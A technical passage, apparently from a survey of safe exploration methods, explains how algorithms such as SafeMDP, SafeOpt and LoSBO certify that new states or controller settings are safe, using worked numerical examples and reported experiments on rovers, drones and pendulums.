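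The algorithm was tested on a simulated 2-by-1-kilometre area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The table shows how much the rover learned about the terrain in 15,000 steps, measured as the reduction in the entropy (the total uncertainty) of its height map.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy |
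|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Even under the strictest requirement in the table, a rover learned more than twice as much, so safety and exploration did not conflict here. Among the rovers with a safety requirement, however, those with a lower required probability explored much more. A requirement of 1 was impossible to meet on this terrain.

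Leaving out the penalty and planning only for the average environment did as badly as having no safety requirement, even with the safety level set to 0.98. At that level, the full method took about 6 seconds to plan each step, compared with 1.6 seconds for unrestricted exploration.

### When outcomes are random

Random outcomes create a different problem, because the system cannot choose which result of an action occurs, even if it knows all the possible results. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends SafeMDP's tests to this case. It requires the system to be able to return with probability 1, however long that takes, without leaving the states classified as safe.

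To find the states that qualify, the method first keeps every state that has an action that might bring the system closer to the permitted set and can't take it outside the safe states. It then repeats the test, now requiring that any unintended outcome of the action lead to a state that survived the previous pass. It stops when a pass removes no more states.

Suppose the door from C to D is faulty. When the robot tries to use it, the robot has a 90% chance of reaching D and a 10% chance of rolling into E. The first pass keeps C, since D and E are both safe, but removes E because it has no exit. The second pass removes C, because an accident there could put the robot in E. The permitted set stays at A and B. It excludes D, even though D has a way back, because the robot can reach D only through C.

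If a failed attempt just left the robot in C, C would qualify, because the robot could keep trying and the chance of ten failures in a row is one in ten billion.

Moldovan and Abbeel's standard is more flexible. At a level of 0.9, it would allow one trip through the door that sometimes leads to E, but not seven trips, because the chance of avoiding E on all seven is only about 48%.

Shinde and colleagues also apply the strict requirement to reaching a new state. The system may aim for a new state only if every state it might end up in is safe and allows a return. This guarantee holds only if the list of possible outcomes is complete, but it doesn't require exact probabilities.

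The method was tested on a simulated ground robot that had to reach a goal on eight maps with unsafe regions. The robot moved in the intended direction 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally left or right. In 80 trials, it always reached the goal and never entered an unsafe state. The comparison method was based on GoOSE, a goal-directed successor to SafeMDP that assumes actions have deterministic outcomes. Even after being modified to check its next intended state and replan, the comparison method reached the goal in 35% of trials and violated the safety constraint in the other 65%.

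These results are for a grid with a finite number of squares. In continuous spaces, keeping track of whole sets of states becomes impractical, so Shinde and colleagues drop the return requirement and check only that the system will arrive safely. Over 425 runs with continuous movement, the robot reached the goal 70% of the time, violated the constraint 7% of the time, and did neither in the remaining 23%. The comparison method succeeded 42% of the time and violated the constraint 50% of the time. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of their method's failures to poor settings for the Gaussian process, so the figures don't show how much dropping the return test worsened the results.

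The return guarantee also disappears when the robot changes its surroundings. In another simulation, a robot arm had to push past containers that looked identical but differed in weight and balance, without tipping any of them too far. Each push moved a container, which could then block the arm's way back.

Sometimes no plan can make return certain. *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar Permanently Shadowed Regions* (Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly, 2023) considers a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole that random faults can delay. The rover can't recharge in permanent shadow, and however large its battery is, a long enough series of faults will drain it before the rover gets out. The paper's policy therefore maximises the probability of getting back to a safe region. Before sending the rover into the shadow, its operators have to decide how high that probability must be.

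## How evidence from inside the permitted set certifies a step outside it

The tests for reaching and returning start from a set of states classified as safe from the evidence. That set has to include some states the system has never visited, or it could never go anywhere new. This requires a way to infer, from measurements taken inside the permitted set, that a point outside it is safe.

### The basic rule

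A system measures the safety margin at a permitted point s and gets a reading m, which is wrong by at most e. The true margin at s is therefore at least m − e. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, then at a distance d from s it is at least m − e − L·d. That number stays at or above zero as long as d is no more than

(m − e) / L.

Every point within this distance of s is safe. The invoice agent's $110 limit came from the same rule, with an error of zero.

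Suppose a machine has a single setting x and its true margin is g(x) = 4 − x, so all settings from 0 to 4 are safe. The operators know only that x = 0 is safe and that the margin changes by at most L = 2 per unit. This bound is twice the true rate. They measure at 0, move to the edge of the newly certified range, measure there, and repeat.

| Measurements so far | Certified up to, with e = 0 | Certified up to, with e = 0.5 |
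|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.625 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.0625 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.28125 |
| no limit | approaches 4 | approaches 3.5 |

The steps shrink because each one is proportional to the remaining margin, which falls to zero at the boundary. With exact readings, each measurement halves the distance to 4, so getting within 0.01 of it takes nine measurements.

The right-hand column applies when the readings are correct. The operators can't know that they are, so they still subtract 0.5 each time. At x = 3.5 the margin is no larger than the possible error, so the rule certifies nothing further. If every reading were 0.5 too low, the process would stop at 3 instead.

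The operators also can't skip the measurements. After the first exact reading, the guaranteed margin at x = 2 is zero, even though the true margin there is 2. Applying the rule again from x = 2 without a new reading would give a step of length zero.

### SafeOpt, step by step

Real measurements often have no firm limit on their error, and the basic rule uses only one reading at a time. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, combines all the readings in a Gaussian process. At each setting x, it forms an interval from l(x) to u(x), which lie β standard deviations below and above the prediction, where β is the confidence width.

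In the original algorithm, a setting is safe if its performance stays above a threshold, so one function measures both safety and performance. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, separated the two, because a controller can perform well on average and still break a limit. Their version allows several constraints. With one constraint, a round goes like this:

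1. Update the intervals with the latest reading. The algorithm keeps only the overlap of each new interval with the old ones, so the intervals never widen and the certified set never shrinks.
2. Certify every setting x′ for which some already certified setting x satisfies l(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0. This is the basic rule, with l(x) in place of m − e.
3. Find the expanders. A certified setting x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some x′ that is not yet certified.
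4. Find the possible optima, which are the certified settings whose upper value for performance is at least as high as the best lower value of any certified setting.
5. Among the expanders and possible optima, measure the setting with the widest interval.
6. Stop when the widest of these intervals is narrower than a chosen accuracy.

Steps 2 and 3 differ only in which end of the interval they use. The algorithm uses the worst plausible margin to determine whether a setting is permitted, and the best plausible margin to determine what is worth measuring.

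For example, a controller has possible settings 0, 1, 2, 2.5 and 3, and L is again 2. The first three settings are certified, with these intervals:

| Setting | Margin | Performance | Expander | Possible optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 to 4.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | no | no |
| 1 | 2.0 to 3.8 | 1.5 to 2.6 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 0.7 to 1.3 | yes | no |

Setting 2 can't be the best, since setting 1 is sure to perform better. SafeOpt measures setting 2 anyway, because its margin has the widest interval and a good result could certify new settings as safe. If the reading narrows that interval to between 1.7 and 2.3, the certificate extends 1.7 / 2 = 0.85 units beyond setting 2, which is enough to permit setting 2.5 but not yet setting 3.

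### The guarantee and its assumptions

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved a guarantee for the version with several constraints, extending the original proof by Sui and colleagues. It needs all of the following:

- There are finitely many settings, and the unknown functions do not change over time.
- The seed contains at least one setting, and every setting in it is safe.
- The operators know a valid Lipschitz constant L.
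- The operators have chosen a suitable kernel, which is the formula for how the link between two points fades with distance, and they know an upper limit B on the norm of the unknown functions under that kernel.
- The measurement errors average zero, and large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution whose spread the operators know.
- The confidence width β follows a formula that combines these quantities.

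Many functions are sums of bumps shaped like the kernel, and a function's norm reflects how many bumps it needs and how large they are. If the kernel's own bump has height 1, a single bump of height 3 has norm 3, and two such bumps far apart have a norm of about 4.2. A jagged function needs many large bumps that partly cancel each other, so its norm is high.

The formula for the confidence width is

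β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

Here σ is the spread of the errors, δ is the acceptable probability of failure, and γ is the most information the algorithm could have gained about the functions by choosing its measurements so far as well as possible. Both γ and β grow as the run goes on.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the algorithm tries is safe and, after enough measurements, the setting it recommends performs within a chosen accuracy ε of the best setting that certified expansion could have reached from the seed. The best reachable setting may be worse than the best safe setting overall. Reaching this accuracy can take many measurements, since halving ε requires at least four times as many under the bound in the proof. The bound is useful only if γ grows slowly enough, which depends on the kernel.

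The single δ covers the whole run, so the risk does not build up from one trial to the next. The guarantee also holds for the worst function that satisfies the assumptions, which include a norm of at most B.

### Tuning a quadrotor in flight

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran the first test on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 quadrotor that had to move one metre sideways and settle. The algorithm tuned two numbers in the controller, one for how strongly the drone reacts to its distance from the target and the other for its reaction to its own speed. Each trial lasted five seconds.

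The researchers gave the algorithm a grid of 10,000 combinations, deliberately including some that were certain to crash the drone. It started from one stable combination that performed poorly and was near unstable ones. Over 30 trials it tried no combination below the safety threshold, and it ended with a controller that moved the drone quickly and smoothly. An ordinary optimiser with the same model would have started with an unstable controller, in the corner of the grid where uncertainty was greatest.

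The first few trials stayed close to the starting point while the algorithm located the safe region. It then spread its trials widely to expand that region, and finally concentrated them around the best combination. The threshold had to be set below the initial controller's performance, because without that margin the algorithm can't certify any neighbouring combination.

The guarantee does not cover this experiment because the researchers fixed β at 2 instead of computing it and dropped the Lipschitz constant L, which they regarded as one more parameter to tune. Without L, they certified any combination whose interval had its lower end above the threshold. To find expanders, they supposed a reading at the top of a combination's interval and checked whether it would certify anything new.

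The threshold was also an indirect test of stability. The researchers measured how well the drone tracked its target and reasoned that an unstable controller would score badly. Thirty trials on one drone show that the method can work on real hardware, but they can't establish a low failure rate.

Zagorowska, König and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation*, say that the need to know Lipschitz constants had limited SafeOpt's practical use. They tuned an industrial positioning system with a variant that needs neither these constants nor a grid. The tuned system tracked 30% better than it did with an existing safe learning method, at sub-micrometre precision, and the tuning took about a seventh of the computation of an exhaustive grid search.

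### Certifying how a system moves

SafeOpt reduces each trial to a single number and ignores what happens during it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to the rule that takes a system from one state to the next.

The aim is to certify a region of attraction, a set of states from which a controller always brings the system back to rest. The main tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity v(x) that behaves like energy. If v falls at every step from every state where v is below some level c, the system stays within that set of states and eventually comes to rest.

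Imagine a robot whose only state is its distance from its resting position, in centimetres, with v equal to that distance. A Gaussian process trained on the robot's motion predicts that it will move from 20 centimetres to 12, give or take 5. In the worst case the robot ends up at 17, so v falls by at least 3. This guaranteed fall is the safety margin in the basic rule, so if the fall changes by at most 2 per centimetre, the check at 20 also covers every state within 1.5 centimetres. A grid of such checks can therefore cover a continuous range, except for a small zone around the resting position, where the fall shrinks to zero and the method needs a separate argument.

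If the robot starts 30 centimetres out, the model predicts that it will end up at 23, give or take 9. The worst case is 32, which is further out than it started, so the check fails. If every state up to 25 has passed, the certified region ends there. The robot can still experiment inside that region and try unfamiliar actions whose worst-case outcome stays inside it. Data from near the edge might cut the uncertainty at 30 from 9 to 4. The worst case would then be 27, which is closer in than 30, so the region could grow.

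If the constraint holds throughout the region, the region is also a safe underestimate of the viability kernel, since the controller keeps the system inside the region. In the 2017 paper, the method improved a neural network policy for a simulated inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, apply this logic to systems with random disturbances. For each possible control, their method estimates where the system is likely to be at each moment, the probability that it is in the safe region, and the probability that it ends somewhere from which the operators can reset it. A new control qualifies only if the lower confidence bounds on the safety and reset probabilities are both high enough. The method then tries the qualifying control whose estimates are most uncertain.

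In the simulated test, a vehicle had to stay inside a square arena with a turbulent patch and finish near the centre. The method tried 1,000 controls, and looser safety requirements let it cover more of the possible controls. The researchers then used the learned model to predict the safety of 1,000 controls. The mean squared error was 0.70 with an allowed failure probability of 0.1, and 0.002 with no safety requirement. Since the true value lies between 0 and 1, an error of 0.70 means that the model learned under the stricter requirement gave almost no information about most controls. Its estimates drift towards zero far from the data, so it was probably rating safe controls as unsafe, which is a safer mistake than the reverse.

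Three details weaken the guarantee in practice. The safety requirement applies to each moment separately, so the chance of leaving the safe region at some point during a run can be higher than the stated limit. The number of repeat runs the theory requires per control can grow with the cube of the number of controls tried, whereas the test used 200 simulated runs to estimate probabilities. The confidence widths again depend on norm limits that the operators have to supply.

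### When the constants are wrong

The guarantees above depend on constants that operators rarely know. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) made this their central criticism of SafeOpt in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*. As far as they could tell, every implementation of the algorithm and its variants had set the confidence width by rule of thumb. The quadrotor experiment and the SafeMDP rover used 2, and other projects used 3 or 4.

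One experiment tested whether using a smaller β than the formula gives matters. It used 100 random functions with a norm of 10, for which the formula would give a β above 10, and 10,000 noisy data sets drawn from each function. The intervals were computed with β = 2. On average, the true function left the intervals at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. This number varied enormously between functions, so an engineer could use β = 2 for years on well-behaved problems without discovering that the intervals often fail on others.

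A wrong interval doesn't always cause an accident, because the error may be somewhere harmless. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each function with 20 measurements per run. The table includes their own alternative, LoSBO, which certifies settings by the basic rule alone.

| Method | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
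|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, β from the formula, norm limit of 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, β from the formula, true norm of 10 | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The runs that used the formula had a target failure rate of 1%. With the correct norm limit, they stayed well below it. With the limit set to a quarter of the correct value, the average failure rate still looked acceptable, but the rate on one function was 13 times the target. The worst case matters because the guarantee is supposed to hold for every function.

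When the norm is unknown, guessing high doesn't solve this, because an overly cautious limit stops many runs before they start. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Many of them can produce only lower limits from data, but safety requires an upper limit.

LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process, but only to decide which certified setting to measure next. A bad model can therefore waste measurements but can't cause an accident. If L and the limit on measurement error are correct, LoSBO is certain to be safe, as shown by the short derivation at the start of this section. The rule also works if the error limit varies from point to point, or if another known function of distance replaces L·d.

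LoSBO has no proof that it will explore everything within reach. Noise alone can also make a safe setting near the boundary produce a negative reading, which might trigger an emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues avoided such false alarms by subtracting twice the error limit, but this made the steps smaller.

The more serious problem is that LoSBO needs L. In the experiments, the researchers computed it by taking the steepest slope of the true function on a fine grid and adding 10%. Nobody can do that with a real machine, so the zeros in the table are results for the case where L is right.

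When L is too small, the rule certifies unsafe settings. In the example with g(x) = 4 − x, the true rate of change is 1. If the operators believe L is 0.8, the first exact reading certifies every setting up to 4 / 0.8 = 5, where the margin is −1.

Data from inside the permitted set may not show that L, the assumed limit on how fast the safety margin can change, is too small. Suppose the margin starts at 4 and falls by 0.5 per unit up to x = 2, then by 3 per unit after that, so the safe settings end at 3. The operators have tested settings between 0 and 2, found a slope of 0.5 everywhere, and doubled it to be careful, giving L = 1. Their reading of 4 at x = 0 then certifies every setting up to 4, where the true margin is −3. SafeOpt-style algorithms tend to choose such settings, because uncertainty is usually greatest at the edge of the certified set.

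Smaller steps would have helped here. If the operators had gone from 2 to 2.5, they would have seen the margin drop by 1.5 in half a unit, which is impossible if L is 1. But the rule doesn't require small steps, and they would also fail if the margin dropped suddenly enough.

Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L during the run for a similar reason: the measurements used for the estimate would already have to be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests getting the constant from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulations instead. An engineer can at least interpret L as the fastest rate at which the margin can change, whereas a norm limit has no such everyday meaning.

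### Sampling noise and functions instead of assuming constants

Two later methods replace some of the constants with simulation. Both use the scenario approach, which draws many random examples and sets a limit that contains them all. A formula gives the number of examples needed for the limit to also hold for a new case.

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) applies this to measurement errors. Standard SafeOpt assumes that large errors are very rare and, usually, that errors have the same spread at every setting. The new method only needs a way to simulate the errors. In each round it simulates a batch of errors and takes the largest as its limit. The paper's experiments allowed a 10% chance that a new error exceeds the limit, with 99.9% confidence in that figure across all rounds. For a single function, this takes few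 simulated errors, with 71 in the first round and 171 in the two hundredth.

In one example, the errors grew with the setting and were sometimes very large. The standard method tried an unsafe setting and the new one did not. But the standard method assumed errors on a scale of 0.00001, while the true scale was a fifth of the setting's value. The comparison therefore shows how dangerous a wrong noise constant can be, but not how the standard method would have done with a sensible one. The new method also tuned two parameters of a simulated robot arm for 200 rounds without a violation. It still requires the norm of the unknown function, which the researchers set to 1.

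*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* also removes the need for the norm and the Lipschitz constant. The operators specify a recipe for generating random functions that could plausibly describe the machine. The method draws many functions from the recipe, adjusts each one to fit the readings so far, and takes the lowest and highest values at every setting. These values form a tube that should contain the true function. The recipe can include functions with sudden jumps, which have no Lipschitz constant.

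In an example with 1,000 settings, the standard formula required 21,338 random functions for a 90% chance that the tube contains the true function, with 99.9% confidence. Only 41 of those functions determined the tube's edge. A refined version draws some functions, counts how many determine the edge, and then works out whether it has drawn enough. It needed 674 functions, or 1,877 including earlier attempts, and its tube was narrower over most of the range.

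The researchers then tuned two controller parameters on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pendulum attached to the arm's end. Starting from one safe pair of values, the algorithm ran 20 experiments. The arm always stayed within 90 degrees of its central position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright, as the constraints required. By the end, the pendulum wobbled much less.

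The formal guarantee is much weaker than this record. It applies to each experiment separately and allows each one a 10% chance of failure. If all 20 experiments carried that full risk independently, the chance of no violations would be about 12%. SafeOpt's δ, by contrast, covers a whole run.

The guarantee also assumes that the true function is a typical product of the recipe. For the pendulum, the researchers built the recipe from a standard kernel and chose its length scale (0.01) and the spread of its random coefficients (0.1) themselves. If the real machine changes more abruptly than these numbers imply, the tube can be too narrow, as an interval can be when β is too small. They leave the study of wrong recipes to future work.

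## The largest set that stepwise expansion can reach

On the machine with margin 4 − x, the basic rule certified settings up to 4 with exact readings and up to 3.5 with an allowance of 0.5 for error. More measurements would not have extended either limit. Every certification rule has such a limit, which depends on the seed, the rule and the true margin.

### The expansion limit

Suppose the operators know the true margin to within e everywhere in some set S. The expansion operator adds to S every point that the certification rule could then prove safe. If the system has to travel between states, new states must also pass the tests for reaching and returning. A second application may add more points, because the rule can use the new points to certify their neighbours. The expansion limit is the set reached when further applications add nothing.

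Suppose the machine accepts only multiples of 0.5, the seed is 0, and L is again 2. The table shows the highest setting in the set.

| Applications of the operator | e = 0 | e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

With exact knowledge, the margin of 0.5 at setting 3.5 is enough to certify settings up to 0.25 units further on, but the next setting, 4, is 0.5 away. Setting 4 is therefore outside both limits, although it is safe.

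Expansion grows from the seed to the smallest fixed point that contains it, whereas the deletion procedure for the viability kernel starts with too many states and shrinks to the greatest fixed point. There can be larger fixed points that expansion never reaches. For the machine, the settings from 0 to 4 are one such fixed point, because the rule would add nothing to them.

Nobody can compute the expansion limit before exploring, because the operator uses the true margin. It serves as a standard for judging algorithms.

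### What "complete" means

Turchetta and colleagues call safe exploration complete if the final set contains the expansion limit at tolerance e and lies inside the limit at perfect knowledge. On the machine with e = 0.5, a complete run ends at 3 or 3.5. They prove that SafeMDP explores completely with probability at least 1 − δ, after a finite number of measurements. Their bound on the number of measurements grows at least in proportion to the number of states in the limit at perfect knowledge.

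Both halves of the claim follow from how the algorithm uses its confidence intervals. As long as the intervals are correct, the algorithm never overestimates a state's margin, so it can't certify anything that couldn't be certified with perfect knowledge. It also keeps measuring until the interval at every expander is narrower than e. The lower end of each interval is then within e of the true margin, which is enough to certify everything in the limit at tolerance e. The algorithm doesn't need to narrow the intervals at other states, because even the highest plausible value there would certify nothing new.

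Exploration is complete only relative to the seed. In the six-room building, the seed of rooms A and B leads to a limit of A, B, C and D. If the robot had started in room E, which has a charger but no exit, the limit would be room E alone, and the robot would have explored completely without leaving it. The same is true of settings, and Sukhija, Turchetta and Lindner (2023) give an example with two separate safe regions, in which SafeOpt can't find the best setting if it starts in the region that doesn't contain it.

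The limit also depends on the certification rule. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024) define a limit that does not use a Lipschitz constant. Their operator adds a setting only if every Gaussian process that is accurate to within e on the current set, and whose intervals contain the true function, would classify the setting as safe. They prove that, when the number of settings is finite, their algorithm eventually certifies this whole limit with probability at least 1 − δ. A run may certify more, because its Gaussian process can be more favourable than the worst one the definition considers.

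Their algorithm can do this because it chooses measurements that are informative about whether other settings are safe. Bottero and colleagues show that a search that selects only for good performance can leave part of the edge unmeasured, even when the best reachable setting lies beyond it.

### Expanding the zone and the model together

Yang and colleagues study the opposite case from SafeMDP: the operators know the constraint but not how the system moves. They assume that motion is deterministic and that the operators can start the system in any state, so a state only has to be viable and the system doesn't need a way back from it. Their theory uses four definitions:

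- An uncertain model, which lists the possible next states for each state and action, is well calibrated if the true next state is always on the list.
- A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs. Every state in it satisfies the constraint, and every next state that might follow has at least one action in the zone.
- The maximum feasible zone under a model is the union of all its feasible zones. With a perfect model, it contains exactly the viable state-action pairs.
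- The least uncertain model for a zone is what remains of the initial model after the operators delete every outcome that the zone's data and the Lipschitz constant rule out.

The procedure finds the maximum feasible zone under the current model, explores all of it, and refines the model as far as the data allow. It then repeats these steps with the refined model to look for a larger zone.

For example, a cart runs on a track with positions 0 to 10, and positions 9 and 10 are over a drop. Its only action, repeated forever, is to run its motor for one cycle, which may move it to a different position. At first the operators know only that a cycle started at 0 or 1 ends at 0, and that cycles started at neighbouring positions end at most 2 positions apart.

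| Round | Maximum feasible zone | New results | Possible results outside the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | none | from 2: 0–2; from 3: 0–4 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 2 → 0 | from 3: 0–2; from 4: 0–4; from 5: 0–6 |
| 3 | 0 to 4 | 3 → 1, 4 → 2 | from 5: 0–4; from 6: 0–6; from 7: 0–8 |
| 4 | 0 to 6 | 5 → 4, 6 → 6 | from 7: 4–8; from 8: 2–10 |
| 5 | 0 to 6 | none | no change |

After round 2, the cart can't get past 4 from positions 3 and 4, so both are added to the zone. Position 5 can't be added yet, because the cart might go from there to 6, then to 8, then over the drop.

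The model can only become more precise, because each update removes possible outcomes and never adds any. The true outcome is never removed if the initial model is well calibrated and the assumed Lipschitz constant is at least as large as the true one.

Removing possible outcomes from the model can't shrink the zone. Every outcome that was possible inside the old zone led back into it, so the remaining ones do too. The old zone is therefore still feasible under the new model, and the new maximum contains it.

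If there are finitely many states and actions, the procedure must eventually stop because there are only finitely many outcomes to delete. Yang and colleagues call the end point an equilibrium, where the zone is the largest that the model allows and the model is the most precise that can be learned from data in the zone.

### Why information has to carry over

Under the same definitions, expansion needs the continuity assumption once the zone is the largest that the model allows. Any addition that satisfies the constraint must then contain a state-action pair that might lead outside the enlarged zone, and the operators have to rule out that outcome without any data from the pair itself.

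Without the bound of 2, the cart's known results at positions 0 and 1 would leave every result from 0 to 10 possible at position 2, so the zone would never grow.

### Why the equilibrium can fall short

The cart in fact goes from 7 to 6 and from 8 to 7, so it could run safely from every position up to 8. But a cart that went from 7 to 8 and from 8 to 10 would have produced the same results at positions 0 to 6 and also satisfied the bound of 2. No algorithm can distinguish these two carts without leaving the zone. The Lipschitz constant cannot be lowered to rule out the second cart, because the results from positions 4, 5 and 6 already differ by 2 at each step.

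Yang and colleagues' definition allows more than one equilibrium, although they write of "the" equilibrium. For the cart, the zone from 0 to 8 is also an equilibrium once the operators know all nine results. The alternating procedure always ends at the smallest equilibrium that the initial model allows, much as the expansion operator ends at the smallest fixed point containing the seed. Knowing more at the start can change where the procedure ends. If the operators had known that the cart goes from 8 to 7, they could have worked out that it goes from 7 to somewhere between 5 and 8, and the zone would have grown to 8.

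### The difficulty of finding the sharpest model

Computing the zone is fairly easy for a small system, since the calculation is iterative, much like the one for the viability kernel. Finding the least uncertain model exactly is much harder, because operators can delete an outcome outside the zone only after showing that no complete model that satisfies the Lipschitz constant includes it.

Yang and colleagues turn this into a problem about graphs. Each possible outcome of each state-action pair becomes a dot. A line joins two dots from different pairs if the Lipschitz constant allows both outcomes to be true. A complete model consists of one dot for each of the N pairs, with a line between every two of them. Such a group is called a clique, and the operators can delete an outcome exactly when it belongs to no clique of N dots.

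Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-complete, and from this Yang and colleagues conclude that finding the least uncertain model is NP-hard. Their argument is incomplete, because they don't show that finding cliques in the special graphs in this problem can be as hard as in graphs generally. The dots in these special graphs fall into N groups with no lines inside a group, and Yang and colleagues say they know of no fast algorithm for finding N-cliques in such graphs.

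The practical method deletes an outcome only if some other state-action pair has no outcome compatible with it. This is safe because it never deletes an outcome that the exact method would keep. But it can keep outcomes that are compatible with each other pair separately yet belong to no complete model, so the final zone may be smaller. The work grows with the cube of both the number of pairs and the number of outcomes per pair. For 1,000 pairs with 10 outcomes each, the bound is on the order of a trillion steps.

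### Completeness in a single continuous run

Operators often can't start a machine in whatever state they like. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) prove a completeness result for a system that learns how it moves during one uninterrupted run. The system starts in a known safe set, where it can stay indefinitely and steer from any state to any other. It follows a policy only if, under every model that fits the data, the policy would satisfy the constraint and return the system to the safe set within a fixed number of steps.

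Among these policies, the algorithm picks one that at least one plausible model predicts will reach a poorly understood situation. That model could be wrong, so the system may never get there. But if it ends up far from the predicted path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the data from the trip will reveal the error. Each trip therefore provides at least a minimum amount of information, whether or not the system arrives. Because the total information available grows slowly, the number of trips has an upper limit.

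When the trips end, the certified policies include every policy that meets three conditions, apart from a little extra time for moving around the safe set. The policy must be safe by some margin, it must return to the safe set in time, and a continuous series of similarly safe policies must link it to one that is already certified. Random disturbances set a minimum for the margin. As before, the guarantee holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

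Prajapat and colleagues also give a version that can stop before it has explored everything. It compares the reward it can guarantee with the best reward that any plausible model allows, and stops when the two are close enough. Operators with one task in mind may therefore not need to explore to the limit.

### What the data have to cover

*On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) works out how much a system must learn if the operators only want to make one particular policy safe. The policy proposes an action, and a safety filter replaces it with the closest action that a learned constraint allows. With a perfect constraint, the filter would always choose the closest viable action.

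A learned constraint can have many errors and still produce the same choices, but it has to allow the viable actions closest to the proposed one. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe prove that a constraint that does this leads to the right choice in every viable state if and only if it also excludes all of what they call the critical set, which contains every unviable action at least as close to the proposed action as the closest viable one.

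The car is moving towards a wall at speed 3, and its driver wants to hold that speed. At a distance of 7, holding is viable and accelerating is not. A constraint that wrongly allows acceleration there does no harm, because the filter accepts the driver's choice to hold. At a distance of 4, only braking is viable. The constraint must now exclude holding, because the driver wants to hold. It must also exclude accelerating, because accelerating is as close to the driver's choice as braking is.

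To learn such a constraint, the system can follow the policy through the current filter. If the constraint wrongly allows a critical action, the filter will eventually choose it, and the system can use the outcome to correct the mistake. In a test on a simple simulation of a hovering ship, the constraint learned from 196 samples still left out 43% of the viable state-action pairs, but the filtered policy differed from the best one by only 2% of the range of actions on average. When the policy proposed random actions instead, almost the whole viable set mattered, and the constraint left out only 9% of it after 197 samples.

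The ship failed four times while learning under the first policy, so this method doesn't meet the standard of safe exploration. It has no certification rule and identifies fatal actions partly by trying them. A certified set excludes the critical set from the start if its assumptions hold, so expansion only has to continue until the set includes the closest viable actions. But Massiani and colleagues point out that the critical set moves when the policy changes. If the driver at distance 7 now wants to accelerate, the previously harmless error in the learned constraint will cause a crash.

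## Why expansion can stop too early

Expansion stops too early if it ends while more safe territory is connected to the permitted set. On the machine with margin 4 − x, every setting up to 4 is safe, so a run that ends at 3 has stopped early. That loss is small, but the same causes can end expansion at the seed or just short of a large safe area. Operators may be unable to tell such a stop from the real edge of safety.

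### How much margin a step needs

Suppose the settings are a distance Δ apart and the operators know the margin at each permitted setting to within a tolerance e. They can be sure of certifying the next setting only if the current one has a true margin of at least

e + L·Δ.

This follows from the basic rule. The table applies it to the machine, starting from 0 with a tolerance of 0.5.

| L | Margin needed, steps of 0.5 | Expansion ends at | Margin needed, steps of 0.1 | Expansion ends at |
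|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4.5 | never starts | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The margin actually changes by 1 per unit, so all four values of L are valid. But with L = 8, the first step of 0.5 needs a margin of 4.5, and the seed has only 4. If steps could be arbitrarily small, expansion would approach 3.5 for every L in the table. An overcautious L would then require extra measurements but wouldn't change where expansion ends.

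Operators often can't choose the size of the steps. If the invoice agent's card came only with limits of $50, $250 and $500, the agent would stay at $50 forever, because its record is only enough to certify limits up to $110.

A robot also passes through the states between two checked ones, where the margin could fall and then recover. Shinde and colleagues therefore ask for an extra margin of L·d/2 at every state, where d is the longest step the robot can take. With L = 2 and steps of 0.5, that adds another 0.5.

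Finer steps also need a larger grid, which soon becomes unmanageable with many parameters, as it does for the viability kernel. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, ran SafeOpt on simulated robots with up to eight adjustable parameters. SafeOpt hardly explored on the two robots with six and eight parameters, even when its assumptions were loose enough to cause accidents elsewhere. They attribute this to the coarse grid.

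### Weak seeds and extra constraints

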